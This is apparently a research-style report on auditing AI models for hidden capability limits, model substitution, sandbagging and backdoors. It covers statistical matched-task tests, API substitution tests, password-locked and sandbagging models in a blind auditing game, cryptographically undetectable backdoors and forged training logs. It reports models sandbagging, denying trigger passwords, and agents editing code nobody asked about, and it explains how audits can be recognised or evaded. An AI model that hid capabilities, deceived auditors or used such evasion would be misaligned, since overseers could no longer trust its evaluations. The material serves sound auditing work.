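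Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* reports that code for a system run by the Islamic State had nearly twice as many flaws as usual, which fits this explanation. Beijing has no quarrel with that group that other governments don't share, so the model may write worse code for any group it has learned to associate with harm. The customer gets the same insecure program whether or not the effect was intended. But a company can fix an accidental association once somebody reports it, while a company that intended the effect has reason to hide it better.

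A careful supplier would include this in its regression tests, by giving the model the same tasks with different customers named and comparing the results. Customers can run the same tests, and CrowdStrike advises them to test a model in the setting where they will use it rather than rely on general benchmarks. Such tests find only the conditions that somebody thinks to vary. Political names were an easy guess for a Chinese model, but a commercial condition, such as a particular rival's software library, would be much harder.

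### Can a supplier switch off an army's model?

The United States government raised the same worry about an American supplier in 2026. Anthropic's contracts barred the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused. In March, the department designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged both designations in court.

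Part of the government's case was that Anthropic might alter or disable the model. In a memorandum, Under Secretary Emil Michael cited the company's ability to change "guardrails and model weights". He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation, and that this raised doubts about whether the company would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding. At a hearing in May, a government lawyer said the software might contain restrictions "that the government isn't aware of", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

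Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) replies that once Claude is running in the department's classified systems, the company can't see how it is used, alter it or turn it off. The company can influence the model only before deployment, and the government tests every version first. The brief also argues that a real saboteur would have accepted the contract quietly instead of objecting in public.

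The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found it undisputed that Anthropic had no backdoor access to the deployed model, and noted that the government had backed away from claiming otherwise. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, has a monitor that records risk scores for prompts, but the monitor can't intervene and Anthropic can't read the scores. The ban on certain uses existed only in the contract. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings are opaque, which left "trust" as its only argument specific to Anthropic. In August, the court set aside one of the two designations, partly because it found that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech.

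The court also described a limit that affected a government user by accident. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and the court found no sign that the agency suspected malice.

The government's stronger argument is about future versions. In September, a federal appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's response to the point about access, which was that Anthropic shapes each new version through training and the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". This is technically sound, because a customer who can inspect today's weights still depends on whoever trains the next ones, and a failure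 with a rare trigger could pass the government's tests. Three weeks after the May hearing, Anthropic introduced hidden limits in Fable 5, which shows that a supplier may secretly weaken answers for reasons it considers good. However, those limits applied to a model that Anthropic served itself.

But this argument applies to every supplier that trains its own models, so it can't by itself explain why Anthropic is riskier than the others. The judges disagreed about what would explain it. The majority read the law as covering any manipulation that denies a product's function, and said the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Henderson, dissenting, read the law as aimed at subversive and deceptive acts, not at a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions. Under the majority's reading, a supplier's purpose and openness don't affect whether it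 counts as a risk, so an announced limit can fall under the same law as a secret backdoor. That makes some sense for a commander who needs the model to work, regardless of why it might fail. But it also gives suppliers less reason to disclose the limits they set.

A customer that uses a model for critical work can protect itself without settling this argument. It can hold its own copy of the weights, check the signature, test each update on its own tasks and keep the previous version ready. This prevents a supplier from disabling a working system remotely, but customers who reach a model only through an API can't do it. The customer also still depends on the supplier, because an old model falls behind and a replacement takes time to install. When the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products, it gave them up to 180 days.

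## Checking from outside with queries alone

A customer who has only API access to a model can send requests and compare the answers, but can't inspect the weights or check a signature on them. Comparing answers is enough to detect many hidden limits if the customer has some idea of what triggers them.

### Matched tasks

The basic method is to give the model pairs of tasks that differ only in the condition suspected of making its work worse. Suppose an evaluator suspects that a coding model does worse work when the code is for training language models. The evaluator writes this suspicion down before sending any queries, then collects several hundred small jobs, such as speeding up a matrix multiplication or repairing a program that loads data. The evaluator writes two versions of each job, describing the code as part of a system for training a language model in one and as part of a weather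 simulation in the other. The files, the length of the request and the tests the code must pass are the same in both.

The evaluator also fixes the scoring in advance, for example by counting a solution as a success if it passes every test within a set time. Otherwise, someone could nearly always find a measure afterwards that suggests a capability was removed. If a person or another model has to judge the code, the judge shouldn't know which version it came from.

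Each task should start in a new session, and the tasks should run in random order so that a server fault one afternoon affects both versions equally. Where the supplier's terms allow it, the tasks should go through several accounts, because a supplier could limit particular customers or treat known testers unusually well. For every answer, the evaluator records the date, the settings, the model's exact name and any fallback notice. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that when Fable 5 launched, outside testers couldn't readily tell which model they were getting. On one programming benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%, so a score there would be Opus 4.8's.

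A gap between the two versions can still have an innocent cause, because machine-learning code may be harder for other models too. The evaluator can check this by running the same pairs on another supplier's model. If the suspected model scores 80% on the weather versions and 70% on the language-model versions, while the other model scores 78% and 75%, the other model's 3-point gap leaves 7 of the 10 points unexplained.

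Changing only the stated purpose of a query won't reveal a limit on a skill. Fable 5.2 should be equally weak at optimising kernels whatever the kernels are for, so a customer has to compare it with a different model or a dated earlier version. Suppliers withdraw old versions, so a careful customer saves a set of answers for later comparison on the day a model comes out.

Finally, the evaluator repeats the test with new tasks. If there is no real difference, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate will raise an alarm both times in only 1 of 400 cases.

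### How many tasks it takes

The number of tasks depends mostly on how small a drop the evaluator wants to detect. If p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with the condition, the usual approximation for the number of tasks in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, the chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, the chance of detecting a real difference of this size. For a fall from 80% to 70%, n = 7.84 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 290.

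| Fall in success rate | Tasks per group |
|---|---|
| 80% to 60% | 78 |
| 80% to 70% | 290 |
| 80% to 75% | 1,090 |
| 80% to 79% | 25,600 |

Halving the drop roughly quadruples the work, so an owner who lowers quality by one or two points is fairly safe from most customers.

The formula assumes that the two groups contain unrelated tasks. Matched pairs usually need fewer, because a job that is too hard in both versions doesn't add noise to the comparison. Suppose the model fails only the language-model version in 15% of pairs and only the weather version in 5%. The drop is still 10 points, but about 155 pairs are enough to detect it. Adding a second model as a control increases the number needed. The evaluator would need about 1,170 unrelated tasks in each of the four groups to confirm the unexplained 7 points in the earlier example.

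Testing more conditions also makes false alarms more likely. An evaluator who tests 20 harmless conditions at the 5% significance level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. A simple correction is to divide the 5% by the number of conditions, which gives about 0.04% for CrowdStrike's 120 combinations.

### Rare limits

Random sampling is nearly useless against a limit that applies to very few requests. Anthropic expected its first limit on AI development to affect 0.03% of traffic. The chance that n random requests include at least one affected request is

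1 − (1 − 0.0003)ⁿ

which reaches 95% at about 10,000 requests. Even then, the evaluator would probably not recognise it among the model's ordinary mistakes.

Comparing average scores is even less practical. If the limit cuts success on affected requests from 80% to 50%, the average across all traffic falls by 0.009 percentage points. Detecting that drop would take about 310 million tasks per group.

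Targeted sampling makes the limit much easier to detect. If the evaluator sends only requests about pre-training pipelines and chip design, and the limit affects 30% of them, nine requests give a 95% chance of including an affected one. The average score falls by 9 points, which takes about 350 tasks per group to detect. If every request is affected, 36 tasks per group are enough. The evaluator should therefore spend most of their effort guessing where the limit applies, starting with the published policy.

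### Is this the model it claims to be?

Matched tasks measure quality. Related tests check whether an API serves the model it advertises, because a supplier could secretly route requests to a cheaper model.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collected answers to the same prompts from an API and from a trusted copy of the model. They counted how many tokens matched, position by position, between pairs of answers, and calculated

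D = (average match within the trusted answers) + (average match within the API's answers) − 2 · (average match between the two sets)

If both sets come from the same model, D should be close to zero. If answers match in 12 positions on average within one set, 14 within the other and 11 between them, D is 12 + 14 − 2 × 11 = 4. To judge whether 4 is large, the tester repeatedly shuffles the answers between the sets, recomputes D and counts how often it is at least 4.

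With about 10 answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median power of 77.4% against changes such as coarser rounding of the weights. It was much weaker against mild rounding to 16 bits. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints, each a supplier's version of a Llama model, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published, some by as much as a different model would have.

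The fine-tuning experiments matter more for capability removal. The test could detect that a model had been briefly trained on code more than half the time, using only its continuations of Wikipedia passages. If an owner adds a limit by retraining the whole model, the change may therefore leave traces in answers on unrelated subjects, though detecting them requires answers from before the change.

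The method works poorly when a supplier replaces only some of the answers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that when a fifth of the answers came from a compressed copy of the model, the test flagged the substitution about as often as it would by chance. Simpler checks did worse. When asked to identify themselves, models gave at most a family name and a developer, and a system prompt could make them give a false identity. Benchmark scores hardly changed after compression, and a supplier can attribute a low score to temperature, the setting for how randomly a model picks its words, if it doesn't disclose that setting. Exact comparison also failed because, even with randomness switched off, slight differences in hardware and software meant that answers from commercial services never fully matched those from a local copy.

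### Newer tests for substitution

Later tests use fewer requests or tolerate more variation between honest suppliers. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) use the fact that models have favourite answers when asked to choose at random. They put five simple questions to an API 50 times each and compared the answers with 1,000 stored answers per question from a trusted source. Across 16 current models, this clearly separated honest service from complete substitution. For the four models they studied most closely, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time, and an audit cost at most five cents. In simulations, they could also use the same answers to identify the substitute model and the share of requests it handled.

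*KBF* (2026) is another cheap test, which uses questions at the edge of what a model knows. It caught all 155 substitutions that would have saved a supplier money and rejected none of 16 honest controls. With so few controls, though, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 17%. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) adds a small pilot that predicts how hard an audit will be before the auditor pays for the rest of it.

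Partial substitution remains harder to detect. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, score each answer by how surprising it is to a local copy of the claimed model:

z = Σ(surprisal − expected surprisal) / √(Σ variance)

The sums run over the answer's tokens, and a token's surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that the local copy assigns to it. If an honest supplier uses unusual settings, all the scores shift together, so the method first chooses the temperature that brings their average closest to zero. It then counts the answers that still score above 3. In one setup, more than 7 such answers out of 200 triggered an alarm.

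These are the chances of detecting substitution with 200 requests, depending on the share of answers that came from the substitute:

| Claimed model | Substitute | Answers | 5% | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Short | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous release, outside host | Short | 9% | 33% | 73% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous release, outside host | Long | 19% | 69% | 98% |
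| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous release, developer's own host | Long | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Related model, Gemma-4-26B | Short | 29% | 89% | 100% |

The same substitute was fairly easy to detect from one host and almost impossible to detect from another, so a pass is weak evidence of honesty. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on 26 ordinary honest endpoints. Mei and colleagues also adjusted two earlier tests, model equality testing and the test from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), to tolerate the same range of honest settings. After that, neither ever detected 10% substitution. These were their own adaptations of rival methods, but tolerating every honest setting does make a test less able to detect a dishonest one.

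A supplier that recognises an audit can also send the audit's requests to the genuine model. Audits are easier to recognise when they use fixed questions, such as asking for a random number, than when they use the customer's ordinary work. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied model equality testing to unofficial resellers and found models that differed from the official ones. It warns that passing the test doesn't certify honest service.

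### Using these tests on a hidden limit

Tests for model substitution were built to catch dishonest resellers, and they are only partly useful for checking whether an owner has limited its own model. Mei and colleagues' method needs the weights, so nobody outside Anthropic could run it on Fable 5. The random-choice test needs only a trusted API, but there may be no independent one if the owner is under suspicion. That test would also miss a limit that applies only to AI research, because the model's answers to questions about random numbers would not change.

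A customer can get around some of this by choosing different prompts. Suppose a customer suspects that Fable 5 secretly passes kernel questions to Opus 4.8. They can send both models the same questions, some about kernels and some about other code, and run a model equality test on each set of answers. If the models' answers look alike on kernels but not on other code, a hidden fallback is the likely explanation. This test wouldn't detect a steering vector, because a steered model's answers needn't resemble those of any model the customer can reach.

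The customer can also compare an API's current behaviour with its past behaviour, which is the aim of *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026). This can reveal a limit that the owner adds after release, but not one present from the start. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) proposes continuous monitoring of general behaviour, partly because repeated tests of specific skills are expensive. However, the specific skill usually matters most when checking for a hidden limit.

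### False alarms

A real difference in quality often has a cause other than a hidden limit. In August 2025, users complained that Claude had got worse, and Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes this to three faults in the software that serves the model. One fault sent 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers at first, and 16% in the worst hour. Follow-up requests tended to go back to the same server, so some users were affected repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

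That kind of fault can ruin a test run in a single session, because the answers are no longer independent. If each session contains m tasks whose results have correlation ρ, the evaluator needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many tasks. With 10 tasks per session and a correlation of 0.2, the evaluator needs about 810 tasks instead of 290.

To a user, changed settings can look much like a removed capability. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains a wave of complaints in spring 2026 about the company's coding tool. Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that repeatedly discarded the model's earlier reasoning, and added an instruction to write shorter replies. That instruction lowered the score on one evaluation by 3%, a drop the company's tests before release had missed. None of these changes affected the API, so a customer who ran the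 same tasks through both the tool and the API could have narrowed down the cause without Anthropic's help.

Changes in settings can also make the statistical tests flag a model that hasn't been swapped. When Miao and colleagues kept the model the same but asked for a different answer style or format, DeepSeek's model passed at most 1% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed at least 69% of the time after minor changes such as a neutral system prompt. Another supplier hadn't swapped the model but had changed its behaviour by openly adding its own system prompt. Mei and colleagues' test flagged this supplier in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones.

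Coding agents also make many changes that nobody asked for. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found unintended changes to the body of the code in up to 59% of cases on coding tasks, and changes to unrelated files in up to 21.5% of file-management tasks. In *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026), five models kept editing code after it needed no more work, mostly with superficial rewrites that made it longer. An unexplained edit in a training script is therefore weak evidence on its own. A customer can learn more by checking whether such edits are more common, or more harmful, in the suspected kind of task than in its matched partner.

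Tasks unlike anything in the training data cause similar trouble. When Breunig worked on websites with Claude, simple prompts were often enough, but he found it frustrating on unusual experiments. He suspects that AI companies rarely notice this, because their own engineers help decide what a model treats as normal. Research on new training methods is unusual almost by definition, so a model may do badly at it even if nobody has deliberately limited it. The control tasks should therefore be equally unfamiliar, such as a strange problem in weather simulation rather than a routine website.

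### Why a confession proves little

Several of the users who accused Claude of sabotage in November 2026 offered its apologies as evidence. Models' accounts of themselves are unreliable, even when nobody pressures them. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models how often they would show behaviours such as abandoning a correct answer under pushback, then measured what they did. The correlation between prediction and behaviour was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Showing the models the exact test questions raised it to 0.24. But a model's answers about AI agents in general predicted its behaviour just as well, at 0.28, and other models' answers about themselves predicted it better, at 0.35. Larger models were no better at identifying their own tendencies.

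Models sometimes confess to deliberate underperformance they were never trained for. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, asked ordinary models and models trained to underperform 11 yes-or-no questions about deliberate underperformance. Llama 3.3 70B, an ordinary model, falsely confessed on 3 of the questions, and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, also ordinary, on 6. All five models trained to underperform said yes when asked whether they had been trained to underperform on certain evaluations, but so did both ordinary Llamas. Three other ordinary models answered every question correctly, so the problem depends on the model.

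Denials are no more reliable. Three of the altered models had a password that switched their behaviour during evaluations, but denied having one. Cooney and colleagues also trained models to do badly at mathematics in English, perform normally in other languages, and deny this when asked. Questioning such a model doesn't reveal the difference, but giving it the same problems in English and Spanish would reveal it quickly.

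Asking a model why it did something can still suggest explanations to test. Breunig describes a colleague who always asks, because the answer often brings up a forgotten instruction from much earlier in the session. The user can then remove that instruction and run the task again to check whether it was the cause.

### What queries cannot settle

A well-run test can show that a system does worse under a particular condition, but not why. A 10-point drop on language-model code could come from a secret filter, a side effect of safety training or a shortage of good examples in the training data. Miao and colleagues note that their own test can't distinguish a substituted model from a hidden prompt or an added tool. Queries can rule out some innocent explanations. For instance, if the drop disappears when only the customer's name changes, lack of skill isn't the cause. But either an accidental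 association or a deliberate rule can produce that pattern, and establishing intent takes records or testimony from inside the company.

Queries also can't prove that no hidden limit exists. If a model passes 10,000 random tasks without failing, the evaluator can be 95% confident that it fails on less than 0.03% of tasks like those. These results give no evidence about triggers that none of the tasks contained. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are 2.5 billion possible two-word triggers and 125 trillion three-word ones. A trigger might also be a date, a customer's account or the contents of a file.

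An honest report of a negative result therefore states the conditions tested, the dates, the settings and the smallest drop the test could reliably have detected. Another evaluator can check the claim "We found no fall of 10 points or more on these 300 tasks in November", but not the claim that the model has no hidden limits.

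## Checking with access to the weights and records

An auditor who has a model's weights can train the model further and inspect its internals, and one who also has the owner's records can check how the owner made it. This access helps the auditor find out whether a capability that the owner claims to have removed is really gone, and whether anyone has removed or planted something that the owner hasn't declared. Queries alone leave both questions open. A declared removal is much easier to check than an undeclared change, because the auditor knows what to test for. For example, to audit the coding agent that should repair security holes but not write exploits, the auditor collects exploit tasks and tries everything that might get the agent to solve them.

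### Reading a relearning curve

Auditors check a declared removal mainly through elicitation by fine-tuning. They train a copy of the agent on correct demonstrations of the target task, then test it on other tasks of the same kind. If an agent that was very bad at writing exploits becomes good at it after one or two demonstrations, it almost certainly had the skill already, because so few examples couldn't have taught it.

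After thousands of demonstrations the result is harder to read, since any capable model would learn something from them. The auditor therefore needs a reference model that never had the skill, and trains it in the same way on the same demonstrations. For any score s, the two learning curves give a ratio:

head start at s = (demonstrations the reference needs to reach s) / (demonstrations the audited model needs)

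A value near 1 means the audited model has no advantage. The unlearned biology model that Shilov and colleagues tested scored about 7 relative to their filtered models.

Even the reference learns the skill with enough training. Roland and colleagues tested with half a million tokens, and they warn that an attacker with far more data should expect to restore part of what filtering removed. Anyone who claims that a capability is gone therefore has to state how much training the claim covers.

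The choice of reference can decide the result because untraining differs from unlearning, a distinction that Triantafillou and colleagues draw. A reference retrained on everything except the exploit write-ups that the owner found can still write exploits, so the auditor would find no head start even if the audited model kept the skill. To test whether the skill is gone, the auditor needs a reference trained on no exploit write-ups at all.

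Few owners would train a frontier-sized reference model for an audit. A smaller one costs less, but it may learn more slowly because of its size, which would exaggerate the audited model's head start. The auditor can roughly correct for this by teaching both models an unrelated skill that neither has, then dividing the original head start by the one measured on that skill.

### Models locked behind a password

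To find out how well fine-tuning uncovers hidden abilities, researchers need models whose hidden abilities they already know. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built such models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained models of about 7 billion parameters to answer as well as they could when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the full performance without the password, and compared the result with the models' performance when given the password.

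For programming and mathematics, a few good demonstrations brought the models close to their unlocked level, and a single one often closed most of the gap. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains so little information. When asked to explain a mistake in code, the models improved quickly but stopped well short of their unlocked level. The team suspects that the models couldn't imitate those demonstrations well.

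Fine-tuning also unlocked tasks that the demonstrations didn't cover. Training on one area of mathematics restored the others, and training on one subject often restored another that had a different password. Demonstrations from areas that the team hadn't locked worked less well.

Training on poor demonstrations recovered much less. When the team used answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below their unlocked level, however many answers they were trained on. Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. Greenblatt and colleagues argue that their result weakens the conclusions one can draw from such a test. The problem gets worse as models become more capable than the people and models that could supply demonstrations.

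An auditor without good demonstrations can still use reinforcement learning if the answers can be graded. In one version, the locked model attempted 640 problems, researchers trained it on 64 of the best answers, and they repeated this cycle 50 times. This recovered most of the lost performance in programming but worked much worse in mathematics, because the model being imitated was so bad at mathematics that the locked model rarely produced a correct answer to learn from. Exploits are easy to grade, since they either work or don't, but if an agent never produces a working one, there is nothing to reward.

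These results are close to a best case for the auditor, because the team hid the abilities with a simple rule and did not try to protect them against fine-tuning. A dishonest owner might. In a test with very small models, those locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as those locked afterwards, though all were eventually unlocked.

### A blind test with five models

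Greenblatt and colleagues knew which models were hiding an ability. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test at the UK AI Security Institute. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to work out which ones were sandbagging, or hiding an ability during tests. The blue team had the weights but didn't know how the red team had trained the models. The red team could also give harmless models odd habits to attract suspicion, which an earlier blind game by Marks and colleagues had not allowed.

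The blue team spent up to 160 working hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It then got another 80 hours in which it could also train them. The percentages show how confident it was that each model was sandbagging:

| Model | What the red team did | Sandbagging? | Before training was allowed | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Made a 70-billion-parameter model imitate one with 8 billion on most tasks | Yes | 25% | 96% |
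| Oak | Made the same large model fail at hacking puzzles | Yes | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Added double negatives to its answers | No | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Made it switch languages while reasoning | No | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Padded a small model with layers that do nothing | No | 95% | 95% |

The blue team judged one of the five models correctly at first and two at the end, while coin tosses would have averaged 2.5. It wrongly flagged all three harmless models at first and two of them at the end. It also said Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy. To win, the team had to be at least 90% confident that each real sandbagger was sandbagging, which probably raised its confidence estimates.

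Reading transcripts failed because Cedar's mistakes looked just like those of a real weak model, while the decoys' odd habits looked like evidence of sandbagging. An automated reader flagged Baobab's score of 49.9% on a science test as suspicious because it was so close to half. In an earlier practice game with simpler models and no decoy habits, the blue team had caught one of the two sandbaggers and raised no false alarms.

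Prompting was no better. The blue team tried encouraging instructions, worked examples and Bible verses, expecting only a sandbagger to improve much. One prompt raised Oak's score on the hacking puzzles by 8 percentage points, but irrelevant prompts raised some harmless models' scores by at least as much, and Cedar improved less than Yew.

Probes trained to recognise dishonesty gave a clear and correct signal on Cedar, but the blue team didn't trust it enough to act on it. The probes also fired on double negatives, as the red team had hoped, and gave no useful information about Oak.

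Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration of the task worked best. It restored Cedar's full performance, which is why the blue team became much more confident. The blue team ran out of time to try it on the hacking puzzles, but the researchers later found that it raised Oak's score there by about 35 points. The password raised Oak's score by only 13 points, so fine-tuning can overstate how much of a model's ability was hidden. Fine-tuning also improved harmless models. Baobab gained 10 points on the science test, and most models became nearly perfect at noughts and crosses, because the opponent always played the same moves and the demonstration showed how to beat it.

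Demonstrations of a different task exposed Cedar, which underperformed across a broad range of tasks, but did not expose Oak. Training the models not to refuse requests had no effect on either. After the game, when they knew the answers, the researchers tried adding noise to the models' internal activity and breaking that activity into simpler features. Both methods looked somewhat promising, but neither would clearly have been enough for the blue team to succeed.

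The result is fairly encouraging for declared removals, where the auditor wants to know the highest score anyone can get from the model. One demonstration of the right task revealed that score whether or not the model was sandbagging. Undeclared changes are much harder to find. Oak is a good stand-in for a model with a hidden limit on one kind of work, and an auditor who didn't think to train it on hacking puzzles would have missed the limit. The game involved only one blue team and ten models, counting the practice round, so it can't provide reliable error rates. Taylor and colleagues add that shallow unlearning could produce a sandbagging model by accident, and its owner might not know the capability was still there.

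### Backdoors that no test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some models can contain hidden behaviour that an auditor would not find, however much time and access they had. In the paper's example, a bank hires a firm to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The firm wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few insignificant details, such as the last digits of the amount requested.

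One method uses a digital signature. The firm keeps a secret key and adds the matching public check to the network, alongside the ordinary classifier. The network checks whether part of each application is a valid signature and, if it is, overrides the classifier's decision. Nobody can produce a valid signature without the key, so no practical number of queries will find an application that the honest and tampered classifiers decide differently. The proof covers any classifier and assumes only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. However, an auditor who inspects the network might notice the part that checks signatures.

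The other method defeats even an auditor who has the weights and the training data. It applies to networks with one hidden layer, whose first set of weights is random and stays fixed:

1. The firm draws those weights from a doctored distribution that contains a secret pattern.
2. It trains the rest of the network honestly on the bank's data.
3. To trigger the backdoor, it adds the secret to an application. This flips the sign of every feature the network computes, and so reverses the decision.

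To tell the tampered weights from untampered ones, an auditor would have to solve lattice problems that cryptographers assume are too hard for any efficient algorithm.

This proof doesn't cover large language models, which have many layers and whose random starting weights change throughout training. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether this kind of backdoor could survive such training. Still, an auditor can't certify that a model has no backdoors just because every known test found none.

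Outsiders who can only poison the training data have a harder time hiding a backdoor. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who teach a model a secret trigger rule through labelled examples. The attacker relies on ordinary training to learn the rule, so a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn it too. If a rule is too hard to learn from examples, poisoning can't install it. In tests on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor both worked for the attacker and stayed hidden from the defender. But the defender needs examples of the trigger, which an auditor rarely has before something goes wrong. The result also doesn't restrict owners, who can set the weights or the random numbers directly.

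### Why weights can't prove what a model learned from

A user who wants personal data erased cares whether the model was trained on it, and the weights don't record that. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) shows that different data can lead to the same weights, because each training step uses only the average gradient of a small batch of examples.

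Different batches can change a model's weights in the same way. For example, if a model has a single weight of 5 and a learning rate of 0.1, a batch of two examples with gradients 1 and 3 has an average gradient of 2, so the weight moves to 5 − 0.1 × 2 = 4.8. Two other examples that each have a gradient of 2 also move it to 4.8. An owner could therefore leave the model unchanged, replace every batch in the training log that contained the user's data, and claim to have trained without that data. Thudi and colleagues call this forging. They conclude that an owner can offer auditable evidence only that it followed a particular procedure, not that it reached a particular set of weights.

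The usual formal definition of untraining already concerns procedures. For every set M of possible models, it requires

Pr[retraining gives a model in M] ≤ e^ε · Pr[untraining gives a model in M] + δ

and the same with the two procedures swapped. Small values of ε and δ mean that the procedures give nearly the same spread of results. These are probabilities over many runs, so an auditor can't tell from one finished file whether the condition holds.

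Forging is harder in practice than the one-weight example suggests. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, recomputed training steps and found that results vary slightly even without forgery, because computers round numbers and may add them in a different order. Existing forging attacks often left errors several orders of magnitude larger, so an auditor who rejects errors above this normal variation would catch them. Suliman and colleagues suspect that finding a perfect forgery made of valid examples may be infeasible even for simple models.

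*The Measure of Deception* (2025) supports this by bounding the fraction of possible data that could forge a given step to within an error ε. The bound is ε^((d − r)/2), where d is the number of values that describe the data and r is roughly the number of directions in which changing them hardly affects the gradient. With ε = 0.01 and d − r = 100, the bound is 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so random data would almost never work. However, an attacker would search for a forgery instead of picking data at random.

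An auditor with the complete log and the computing power to repeat parts of it can catch the forgeries that people know how to make, but the weights alone are not enough to do this.

### Training logs and version histories

A training log for this kind of audit records the data and settings for each step and includes saved copies of the model. The auditor picks steps at random, repeats them and compares the results. Repeating every step would take as much computation as the original training, but a sample can be enough. If the owner falsified 250 steps and the auditor repeats 1% of the log, the chance of picking at least one false step is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 92%. If the owner falsified only ten steps, the chance falls to about 10%.

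If a log passes the check, the auditor knows that the listed data and settings produced the model. The data could still include poisoned documents, because the training steps would repeat just as exactly with them. The random numbers used in training could also be tampered with, and the stronger backdoor for the loan classifier requires no other tampering. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the auditor supply these numbers, or that several independent servers generate them together.

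Owners can protect such records with little effort by signing them and including in each entry a fingerprint of the previous one, so that anyone who later alters an entry must also alter every entry after it. A signed version history shows that nobody has edited the records since they were signed, but an entry may have been false from the start. An owner could also keep two histories and show the auditor the better one. To prevent this, the auditor can collect the latest fingerprint at regular intervals, starting long before any dispute.

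### Attestation by hardware

Hardware attestation ties these records to the machine that does the work. It uses a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that even the computer's operator can't normally read or alter. When a program starts there, the hardware measures the loaded software and signs the result with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that for these AI chips, a remote party checks signed reports from both the main processor and the graphics processor.

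Serving a model this way adds little overhead. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports less than 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and almost none for one with 70 billion. In *EnclaveX* (2026), one attestation took about 1.2 seconds.

Training is harder, because many sealed environments exist only on ordinary processors, which are too slow to train large models. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a scheme that keeps the random numbers and the model's state in the sealed part, sends the heavy calculations to an unprotected graphics processor, and checks them by repeating a random sample. This would also close the gap that doctored random numbers leave in a training log. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes another scheme, in which keys built into the chips sign a record of the software, and another key signs the code and data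 that the owner loads for training.

Attestation proves which software started, but an auditor still has to read the code that matches the fingerprint to see whether it contains anything harmful, such as a steering vector that weakens some answers. Attestation also doesn't make a limit in the weights any easier to detect.

The hardware also has limits. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that NVIDIA's H100 chips don't protect their main memory or the links between chips, though the next generation does. *Technical Options* adds that, as of 2025, NVIDIA didn't claim protection against sophisticated physical tampering. Cloud customers usually rely on the cloud company to guard the machines, but an AI company with its own data centre guards them itself, so the company being audited has the best opportunity to tamper with them.

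### Proofs that a stated model gave an answer

Cryptography can reduce this reliance on hardware. The owner publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the weights without revealing them. For each answer, it can then supply a zero-knowledge proof that those weights produced the answer from a stated input. These proofs would reveal whether the owner secretly switched to a weaker model or steered the network while it ran. They would also reveal a hidden system prompt if the auditor sees the complete input. But they would not detect a limit or backdoor in the committed weights, because those weights did produce the answer.

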